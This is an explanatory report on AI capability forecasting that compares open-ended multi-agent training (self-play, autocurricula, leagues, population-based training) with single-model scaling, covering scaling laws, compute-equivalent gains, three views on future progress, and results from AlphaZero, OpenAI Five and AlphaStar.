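# Forecasting AI capability gains: open-ended multi-agent training compared with scaling single models

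## The two ways of training and how to compare their gains

Most forecasts of how capable AI systems will become, and how soon, extrapolate from the way companies have built large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer trains one large model on more data with more computing power, and forecasters project the improvement forward. A rival approach, with roots in game-playing programs, trains several agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) together. The agents create their own challenges by competing, cooperating or setting each other problems. If developers came to rely on multi-agent training, trends fitted to single models might stop holding. Judging how much that would matter requires shared terms and a way to compare very different kinds of improvement.

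### From pretraining to use

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what follows. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a short word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

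Training runs are usually measured by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. Legislators also use this measure to set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Pretraining takes approximately six operations per parameter per token. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active on any one token, and was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters, that comes to roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its successor, K2.5, was trained on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images.

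*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide built around failed training runs, divides post-training, the stage after pretraining, into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers and mostly teaches form. Preference tuning rewards answers that score well with a learned judge, usually another model that predicts what people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program judges the answers, for instance by running unit tests on code or checking for an exact match with a known answer.

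Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on rewards for the outcomes of its own attempts. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list. The model makes sixteen complete attempts, called rollouts. A test program runs them all, five pass, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices behind those five more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, but someone does have to supply the task and the test. Much of the case for multi-agent training starts from that requirement.

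Finally, users run the finished model, and each run uses inference compute. A reasoning model uses much more of it because it writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. "Scaling a single model" therefore now covers pretraining, post-training (including RL) and inference compute, and a fair comparison has to set multi-agent training against all three together.

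### When the learners supply the tasks

Good tasks are slow to write. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call the shortage of them the "problem problem" and illustrate it with a lone player who places black stones on a Go board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places white stones turns this into the game of Go, which has occupied people for millennia, because each improvement by one side sets a new problem for the other. An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that arises in this way from the learners themselves and changes as they improve.

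In self-play, the most common method, the learner's opponents, partners or problem-setters are copies or earlier versions of itself, as when a backgammon program plays thousands of games against itself. These opponents are always about the right strength, and they exploit the learner's mistakes. In asymmetric self-play, the copies have different jobs. For example, one might write programming puzzles while another tries to solve them. The writer gets the highest reward for puzzles that the solver gets right only some of the time.

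An autocurriculum can also cycle without making progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always plays rock teaches its opponent to play paper. The learner then switches to scissors, and the opponent to rock. Leibo and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen in richer games if the learner forgets how to beat its earlier selves, so successful systems tend to play against many varied old versions as well as the latest one.

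Population-based training trains many models at once, copies the better ones, and varies their settings or opponents. A team might train twenty racing agents with different learning rates (the size of each parameter adjustment) and, every few hours, replace the slowest five with slightly altered copies of the fastest five. The agents need not interact, but if they race each other, their opponents also come from the population.

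Open-ended training, the most ambitious of these ideas, is meant to keep producing new, learnable challenges without a fixed final task. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) develops methods that generate environments at the edge of what an agent can do. One method starts with simple mazes and estimates the agent's regret on each, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score. It keeps the mazes with high regret, trains the agent on them, makes small edits to them, and tests again. Impossible mazes and mazes the agent has mastered drop out because the agent's score is already close to the best possible. Only one agent learns to solve the mazes, so open-ended training and multi-agent training overlap but are not the same.

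The two ways of training also overlap. Both can use RL, and a developer can apply self-play to a pretrained model. The main difference is that the challenges in single-model scaling come from data and tasks that people assembled, while those in open-ended multi-agent training come from the learners.

### Training together and running together

News about "swarms" or "teams" of AI agents usually concerns many copies of a finished model working on one job, not multi-agent training. The difference is whether the agents' experience changes any agent's parameters. If sixteen copies of a model divide up a programming project and their parameters stay fixed, the project may go faster or better, but a new copy of the model will be no more capable than the first sixteen were at the start. The compute they use therefore counts as inference compute. Self-play uses training compute, because the games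 change the player's parameters.

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed what companies have made public about training models to coordinate. OpenAI describes agents working in parallel in its material on Codex, its coding system. Anthropic has described sixteen copies of its model Claude jointly building a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Neither company says in this material whether it used RL to train the models to coordinate. The clearest public case of trained coordination that Zhang found is Moonshot's Agent Swarm, part of Kimi K2.5.

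Agent Swarm falls between the two categories. One model, the orchestrator, splits a task and hands the pieces to sub-agents. RL updates only the orchestrator; the sub-agents are frozen copies from an earlier point in training. The Kimi Team give two reasons for freezing them. Training everything at once was unstable, and it is hard to judge each agent from the final answer, since a team can succeed despite a bad sub-agent or fail despite a good one. The orchestrator tended to do all the work alone, so the developers added a bonus for creating sub-agents. Because this bonus could lead it to create sub-agents for no purpose, they added another for completed subtasks, which was meant to prevent that. Both bonuses shrink to zero by the end of training. The orchestrator learns from working with other agents, but they do not adapt to it, so Agent Swarm lacks the mutual adaptation that drives an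 autocurriculum.

Running many copies of a model together can become training if the developer collects their successful attempts and fine-tunes the next model on them. The copies' experience then ends up in the next model's parameters. A forecaster can therefore infer little about how a developer trained its agents from the number of agents in a product.

### The scaling law for pretraining

Forecasters trust the single-model recipe largely because its returns follow a curve. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates performance to compute, model size or data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula:

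L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the added loss from its limited training data. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the experiments.

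In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the data from a published chart and found that the original constants were wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. For Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion. The size penalty is then about 0.08, the data penalty a little under 0.08, and the predicted loss 1.97. With ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more data, the predicted loss falls to about 1.92, and with a hundred times to about 1.89. Each tenfold increase removes roughly a third of the remaining loss above the floor. Under this law, the loss keeps falling as compute grows, but each further reduction of the same size takes far more compute.

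The correction did not change the practical advice. For a fixed budget, model size and data should grow in about equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the same ratio using three different ways of counting parameters. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the formula is least accurate when model size and data are badly out of balance. They raised the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, so that size and data interact, and the average error in predicting their largest runs fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. A 5% error matters because, in the Chinchilla example, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than that.

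Even a perfect version of the law would predict only how well a model guesses text. The law has no term for RL or opponents.

### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compare different kinds of improvement by converting them into training compute. They take a model trained with compute C and measure its score on a test with and without a new method. They then estimate the compute C' that would have produced the higher score without the method. The compute-equivalent gain is C'/C.

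Suppose a benchmark score rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and a new method adds 5 points. Five points is half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so the method's gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(5/10), or about 3.2.

Now suppose the method also doubles the total compute. Davidson and colleagues list costs separately, but dividing the gain by the cost gives a net gain of 3.2/2, or about 1.6. Doubling the compute alone would have added about 3 points, so the method accounts for the other 2, and 10^(2/10) is again about 1.6. A method that tripled the compute would be close to worthless in this example, even though the score would still rise by 5 points.

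Whether to measure a gain against training compute, inference compute or both is a matter of judgement. In one case Davidson and colleagues examined, a model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second model picked the best. The gain was more than 26-fold and the extra training used only about 0.05% of the original compute, but each answer needed around 200 times as much inference compute. That is good value for someone who needs a few hard problems solved, but far too expensive for a service with millions of users.

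The measure also depends heavily on the test. Fine-tuning on scientific papers, combined with a majority vote over many answers, had an estimated gain of 1,200,000 on a benchmark of hard competition maths and 6 on one of school-level word problems. Davidson and colleagues regard some of their estimates as implausibly high. A huge figure may mean only that extra pretraining barely changes the score on that test, and if pretraining doesn't change the score at all, the ratio is meaningless.

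Gains also change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Gains from other methods might shrink as models grow. A gain from self-play measured on a small model is therefore weak evidence about the gain on a frontier model, which could be larger or smaller.

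### Scores without a common scale

Game results fit this scheme worst. Players' strength is usually reported as an Elo rating, which converts win rates into points, with a 400-point lead corresponding to an expected score of about 91%. The rating is relative to a pool of opponents, and an agent that only ever plays its current self wins half its games however strong it becomes. Other measures have different limits. Language-model loss can't fall below a certain minimum, and a benchmark score can't exceed 100%. A time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes half the time, has no upper limit but depends on which tasks the testers chose. A gain of 200 Elo points at Go and a drop of 0.05 in loss have no common unit. Pretraining on ten times as much text might do little for a model's Go, which would make the compute-equivalent gain from self-play look almost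 infinite, even though the Go player may have gained nothing on any other task. A comparison therefore also needs to measure transfer, meaning better performance on tasks that were not part of the training.

Laboratories also publish little about how they divide their compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among its evidence gaps, and Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend. Even the Kimi Team, which is relatively open, plots benchmark scores against RL compute on an axis without numbers. Researchers outside the large companies can run the comparison on small models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) split a single compute budget between pretraining and RL and found that the best share for RL rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million, but those models are far smaller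 than Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

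## Three views of where the next gains will come from

Researchers disagree about which kind of training will produce the next large gains in capability. Some expect open-ended multi-agent training to become the main source. Others expect most of the gains to come from continuing to scale single models. A third group expects self-play to matter mainly as a source of training tasks for pretrained models once human data runs short. Many people hold positions in between, and some of the best arguments for each view come from researchers who accept only part of it.

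### Multi-agent training as the main route

The case starts from the "problem problem", the difficulty of creating enough environments to train agents in. Leibo and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. If that is right, an agent becomes only as capable as its environments require, as with the lone Go player who has lined the edge of the board. Researchers usually respond by building more environments, such as mazes, foraging worlds and memory tests. Leibo and colleagues compared this work to designing video games and argued in 2019 that it could not scale indefinitely.

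Leibo and colleagues draw their alternative from biology. Early photosynthesising organisms produced most of the oxygen in the atmosphere as a side effect of solving a problem of their own, and later species had to adapt to it. They think human culture creates challenges in the same way, because each new institution changes the rules for everyone else.

An opponent's improvement has the same effect on a learning program. As the agent tries to keep winning, it reaches positions it had no reason to visit before, and it may find a better strategy there than the one it started with. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". RL can only reinforce behaviour that occurs, and complex behaviour almost never occurs by chance. An improving opponent leads the agent to such behaviour in steps. Cooperation can do the same, since a group has to keep finding ways to stop its members from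 undermining it.

One weakness is that people supplied the game. An autocurriculum in Go produces new Go problems but never a new subject, so the agents solve the "problem problem" only within that game.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, take up that weakness. They first define what it means for a system to be open-ended. The system produces a series of things, which might be designs, proofs or successive versions of a game-playing program. An observer tries to predict each one from those that came before. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

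Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later item T' > T with ℓ(t, T') > ℓ(t, T).

Learnability: for every T and all t < t' < T, ℓ(t', T) < ℓ(t, T).

Suppose a student has studied the first ten versions of a Go program and tries to guess the moves of later ones. Novelty means that, for any later version, an even later one will be harder to guess. Learnability means that the student's guesses about version 30 improve after also studying versions 11 to 20. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because the observer eventually learns what kind of static to expect. If the television instead keeps jumping to arbitrary new channels, it fails the learnability condition, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

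Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A system that produces novel aircraft designs would be open-ended to an engineering student, but a mouse could learn nothing from the designs and a sufficiently advanced alien would find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the observers who matter most.

"Open-Endedness Is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" argues that a superhuman system has to find solutions nobody has written down, because by definition it performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Larger collections of existing text are unlikely to provide that ability on their own. The system has to propose ideas, test them against evidence and choose what to learn from next.

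Hughes and colleagues acknowledge the limits of existing systems. They count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and people who studied its games got better at playing against it. But it did this in only one game, and they say that this kind of self-play cannot by itself discover science that combines several fields. Their other main example, an agent called AdA, trained on a pool of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world. Novelty started to level off after about a month, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network.

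The argument establishes that a superhuman system would have to make discoveries, but not that it must learn among other agents. A single model that proposes ideas and runs experiments could satisfy the same definition. Hughes and colleagues also recommend building on foundation models (large pretrained models, including language models), so they belong partly to the third view.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, make a broader prediction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect a new generation of agents to reach superhuman ability by "learning predominantly from experience", meaning from the results of their own actions, with human data in a lesser role. They grant that human data has given language models "a sweeping level of generality". Experience need not involve other agents, so their essay supports the multi-agent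 view only in holding that the learner's own activity should supply most of the data.

Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. He left Google DeepMind and became a director of the London-based company in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round. The company aims to build superintelligence through RL, using the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that in June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026) describes the company as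 "anti-LLM" (opposed to building on large language models) and its planned systems as "superlearners".

By September the company had added six people it calls cofounders. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that could beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft II. Hughes and colleagues list AlphaStar among the successes of self-play. The hiring suggests that the company will use self-play, although it says it is committed to RL in general. The funding shows that investors take the plan seriously, which is weak evidence that it will work.

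Sutton has taken a different approach, founding Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning throughout their working lives. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they called synthetic data "a big mistake". They argued that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world by acting in it. This objection applies both to language models trained on machine-written text and to agents that train each other inside a simulator. People who agree that human data will not be enough can therefore disagree about whether self-play is the answer.

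### Scaling single models

The pure form of this view has lost support among researchers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes a "relatively broad consensus" that today's recipe of pretraining, post-training and extra inference compute will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defines AGI as roughly the ability of a median human on most cognitive tasks. It says the recipe still lacks much longer working memory, learning that continues after training, and sound decisions in interactive settings. Most of these are extensions of single models, so doubts about pure scaling don't particularly support multi-agent training.

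A more moderate view is that scaling plus steady refinement will keep producing most of the gains, and the record so far supports it. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. They also mention a 500,000-line codebase that AI translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand vulnerabilities that AI found in the Linux kernel. Frontier models produced these results using a great deal of compute. Results like these did not exist when Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that foundation models were not yet open-ended. A handful of discoveries doesn't show that the models can keep making them indefinitely, and developers publish too little to rule out some self-play in the training. Even so, language models began making discoveries well before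 anyone had shown that open-ended multi-agent training could produce a general system.

The second argument is momentum. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware provides about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on it grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). Three more years at that rate would mean a thousandfold increase. Of the routes to superintelligence they consider, only scaling has historical data that a forecaster can fit a model to.

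Scaling single models is the easiest route to forecast, but that doesn't make it the most productive. It may also be getting harder to forecast. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the later stages of training, which often consist of synthetic RL tasks and carefully selected data, have started to match and overtake pretraining in compute use. The best-tested scaling laws describe pretraining, so they cover less of a developer's spending if most of the compute goes elsewhere. The philosopher Toby Ord has also argued that RL scales poorly.

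Third, companies can get around the problem problem by buying training environments, at least for now. The LessWrong post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry that makes RL environments for AI laboratories and puts its size at $10 billion. For cross-border leveraged buyouts, for example, a supplier hires someone who does them for a living to design a simulated workplace with a data room, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Laboratories buy such environments by the thousand and train their models in them.

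Leibo and colleagues may still be right that this can't go on indefinitely, but a $10 billion industry can cover much of ordinary office work before it reaches a limit. A developer that only wants to automate existing jobs may never need challenges that nobody has thought of, and the purchased tasks match those jobs better than any that two agents would create by competing in a simulated arena.

The fourth argument is that systems become general mainly by training on human data, and that RL then improves particular skills. One language model can write poetry and solve physics problems because people have written about both. No game-playing agent has shown anything like that breadth.

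Finally, a stronger model may have less need for a team of agents. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a group can overcome the limits of its individual agents, such as how much text each can take in at once or how specialised its training data is. If those limits are the main reason for using a team, every improvement in the single model makes a team less necessary. Genewein and colleagues also observe that specialisation in today's AI teams is often superficial, with one general model playing several roles under different instructions. Gains in efficiency often come simply from working in parallel. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic increases in capability. However, Naam does not advocate scaling, and doubts that AI systems will improve themselves rapidly in the near future.

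Both sides can appeal to "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton's 2019 essay. Its central claim, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, is that the biggest advances have come from machines that learn to improve themselves with massive compute and little built-in knowledge. Genewein and colleagues use it to argue for scaling. If intelligence is largely a matter of search, they reason, more compute allows more search and therefore more intelligence. They add that brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess, and that the gains have come from searching more efficiently. An advocate of self-play could accept all of this and say that self-play is how a program learns to search efficiently.

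The most obvious challenge to this view is the data wall, the point at which developers run out of new high-quality text. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that this will happen later this decade.

### Self-play as a supplier of training tasks

People who see self-play as a complement to scaling expect the supply of human data to limit further gains. They accept that human data made language models general, and they want the models to generate more training data themselves.

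Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own output stop improving and can get worse. To avoid this, developers can spend extra compute on making the output better than what the model would normally write. For example, a checker can pick out the few correct solutions from many attempts, as in RL, and a model trained on those solutions can attempt harder problems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, improved in a similar way. Its network suggested promising moves, a search improved on them by looking further ahead, and the network then learned from the resulting games.

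Pretraining helps at the start of this loop as well. A program that invents tasks at random will mostly invent useless ones. Hughes and colleagues argue that foundation models have learned roughly what people find interesting, so they can propose variations on existing tasks and judge which are worth pursuing. The open-ended process, in turn, lets the model find things that were not in its training data.

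The most explicit recent statement of this view is *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* by Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), who want self-play to turn a finite stock of human knowledge into an unlimited supply of training experience. One of their experiments shows why human data still matters. They had language models write sets of 1,000 training queries and measured the variety of each set with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct kinds of item. Without any examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12 and GPT-5.5 scored 11. When the prompts drew on a whole dataset of human examples, the score reached 29, higher than the 20 of the reference sample of human examples. Variety doesn't guarantee that the queries are useful for training, but the result is consistent with the idea that self-play extends human data rather than replacing it.

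Yu and colleagues also report a less encouraging result. They trained two small maths models in rounds on problems for which the models had supplied some of the answers themselves. By the third round, average scores had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 45.3 to 50.6 for the one with 7 billion. Further rounds added little or made the models worse, which Yu and colleagues blame on wrong answers building up in the training data. Having a program check every answer would avoid that problem, which may be why self-play research has concentrated on areas such as maths and code.

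Google DeepMind's recent publications also fit this view best. On 19 November 2026, its DeepMind Institute published *What comes after AGI?*, an essay by the research scientist Tim Genewein. Genewein (2026) describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling models and data, technological paradigm shifts, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors). In the longer report, Genewein and colleagues say that progress will probably come along several routes at once and that progress on one may speed up the others.

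None of the four routes is self-play. The "coordination" route differs from the multi-agent view because it mostly concerns agents that are already trained and that divide up work, trade with each other or form something like an automated company. The longer report lists self-play as one of several ways past the data wall and describes autocurricula as an early, weak form of recursive self-improvement. Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, who helped write the 2019 paper on the problem problem, are among the report's fourteen authors. The report gives multi-agent training a much smaller part than the 2019 paper did, though a joint report doesn't show what each author thinks.

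Two other recent papers from Google are about how agents will work together once they are running. They are easy to misread as support for multi-agent training, but they leave open how developers will train the agents. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) rejects the old idea that a single giant mind will bootstrap itself to godlike intelligence. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model.

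The complement view is the easiest of the three to defend, partly because it rules out the fewest outcomes. It would be wrong if agents that started without human data became broadly capable, or if self-generated tasks added nothing beyond what a developer could buy from experts.

### Four questions that separate the views

The three views differ on four points that experiments can test. Not all of their proponents have made explicit predictions, so the table shows the predictions their arguments imply.

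| Question | Multi-agent training is the main route | Scaling single models is enough | Self-play is a complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do returns follow a predictable curve? | Progress continues while agents keep creating new challenges, but new skills are hard to predict | Yes, for pretraining and for RL on set tasks | Gains level off unless developers add fresh human data or better checkers |
| Do skills transfer beyond games? | Yes, if the simulated worlds are rich enough | Very little; breadth comes from human data | Yes for pretrained models, mostly where a program can check answers |
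| Do many agents beat one at equal compute? | Yes, and more so as the agents become more varied | Rarely, and less often as models improve | In training, a mixture beats either method alone |
| Which method costs less per gain? | Multi-agent training, once human data is scarce | Scaling, including purchased tasks | Pretraining first, then self-play as good tasks become expensive |

Hughes and colleagues define an open-ended system as one whose later products are increasingly hard to predict from what an observer knows now. This definition is compatible with a scaling law. A Go program's rating could rise along a smooth curve while its moves keep surprising experts. A forecaster might then know roughly how strong next year's system will be without knowing what it will do. The strength estimate may be enough for someone planning a budget, but someone worried about a specific dangerous skill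 needs to know what the system will do.

The multi-agent view most needs to show that skills transfer to other tasks, since Hughes and colleagues concede that AlphaGo's ability was narrow. The complement view has a transfer problem too, because there is no program to check most of what people want from AI. A model can act as the judge instead, but such judges are easy to fool. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 examples designed around misleading length, formatting or tone. DeepSeek-V3.2 preferred the right answer only 36% of the time, and 75% when it had a written list of criteria. If self-play rewards whatever the judge prefers, a model trained with a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time will learn many bad habits.

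Comparisons at equal compute also depend on whether agents are trained together or run together. Even if training with other agents makes each agent better, a team of them might still perform worse than a single agent given the same inference compute. Evidence about how well teams perform is much easier to collect, but it bears only indirectly on how to train agents.

Cost per gain can't be measured in compute alone, because purchased tasks cost money but use very little compute. A laboratory that pays experts for 10,000 tasks will look more efficient per FLOP than one whose model writes the tasks itself, even if it spends more in total. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a batch of self-generated tasks that costs $1 million today would cost about $4,000 in four years. Experts' fees are unlikely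 to fall like that. Scaling with purchased tasks could therefore be the cheaper method in 2026 but the more expensive one by 2030, provided the tasks models write are as useful as those written by experts.

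## What self-play and populations achieved in games and simulated worlds

The optimistic view of multi-agent training is based on results from 2017 to 2023, nearly all from DeepMind and OpenAI. Programs that practised against copies of themselves became better than almost any human at board games and at two complicated video games. Later projects tried to produce agents that could cope with games they had never seen. These results are strong evidence that self-play can make a program extremely good at a fixed game, but much weaker evidence that the skill carries over to anything else.

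### AlphaZero's loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which started from the rules of a game and random play. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result, where +1 is a win and −1 a loss.

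1. Search. Before each move, the program explores 800 simulated lines of play from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. By the end it has usually spent most of its simulations on the better moves, so the share each move received, π, is a better guide than the network's first guess.
2. Play. The program picks a move at random in proportion to those shares, then does the same for the other side. It continues until the game ends with a result z of +1, 0 or −1.
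3. Train. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The adjusted network then plays the next games.

Training uses no human games. It reduces (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. If the network gave a knight move a probability of 20% and the search spent 480 of its 800 simulations (60%) on it, training pushes the probability towards 60%. If the network's estimate was a slight advantage (v = 0.3) and the player lost (z = −1), the first term is (−1 − 0.3)², or 1.69, and training lowers the estimate for similar positions. The network gradually learns to estimate directly what previously took a search, so the next search starts from better guesses.

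DeepMind trained separate copies of AlphaZero for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to generate games and 64 more to train the networks. The chess copy played 44 million games in nine hours. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat the champion shogi program, with 90 wins and 8 losses. At Go it won 60 of 100 games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, although DeepMind had trained that opponent for only three days and had a much more heavily trained version.

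### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Unlike in chess, both teams act at the same time and see only part of the map, and a player makes around 20,000 decisions per game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained OpenAI Five to play it without search (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Five copies of a 159-million-parameter network each controlled one hero. The current version played itself in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%.

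In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

The system had a good deal of human help. It could play with or against only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts decided which items to buy. The reward depended on resources gathered and deaths as well as winning, and Berner and colleagues considered those extra signals important to the system's success.

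Training took ten months, partly because the team kept changing the system and the publisher kept changing the game. When the team trained a new agent from scratch on the final set-up, it took two months and about a fifth of the compute, and the new agent won more than 98% of its games against the original. The time and compute used for a first success can therefore be a poor estimate of what repeating it would require.

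### Why self-play can go in circles

A learner that trains only against its latest self can cycle, changing strategy repeatedly without getting stronger. A standard remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the learner against an even mixture of all its past versions. In rock-paper-scissors, if the history contains too much rock, paper is the best reply. Paper then builds up in the history until scissors becomes the best reply. As the history grows, these swings change its proportions less, and the mixture approaches one third of each, which no opponent can exploit. The mathematical guarantee of this convergence covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The method also wastes many games on old versions that the learner beats every time.

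Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, developed a more elaborate remedy for DeepMind's AlphaStar. StarCraft II is a game of building an economy and an army, in which players choose one of three races with different units. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which already made it better than 84% of ranked players. Twelve copies then trained in a league. At intervals, the system froze a copy of each learner and added it to the league as a permanent opponent, and by the end there were almost 900 players. The learners had different jobs:

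- Three main agents, one for each race, were the intended product. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against frozen past players. The rest were mostly against players they had forgotten how to beat and old exploiters.
- Three main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses. They did not need to be good against anyone else. After succeeding or running out of time, they went back to the version trained on human games and started again.
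- Six league exploiters trained against all the frozen players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league could handle.

The main agents played the hardest past players most often. If an agent beats a given opponent with probability x, the system picks that opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p controls how strongly it favours hard opponents. For example, if p = 2 and the agent beats three frozen past players 50%, 90% and 100% of the time, their weights are 0.25, 0.01 and 0, so the agent plays the first of them in 96% of these games.

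After 44 days in the league, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official European server. It played under anonymous accounts, with limits on how fast it could act. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not test whether people could learn to beat it through repeated play. In smaller experiments, plain self-play earned a high rating but produced agents that more often lost the ability to beat their earlier versions. In the full league, the exploiters did worse against the main agents over time, which suggests that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit rather than cycling through the same strategies.

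The league still needed human data. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units plays worse when it first tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct steps needed to use them well. Vinyals and colleagues therefore rewarded agents for following build orders taken from human games and penalised them for drifting too far from human play. They found this critical to good performance. AlphaStar fits the complement view at least as well as it fits its common description as a triumph of multi-agent training.

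### Populations without opponents

In the original form of population-based training, the learners never share an environment. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, used it to search for good settings during training. In one version, they trained 10 to 80 agents in parallel and ranked them every few million steps. Each agent in the bottom 20% became a copy of one from the top 20%, and the system multiplied each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.

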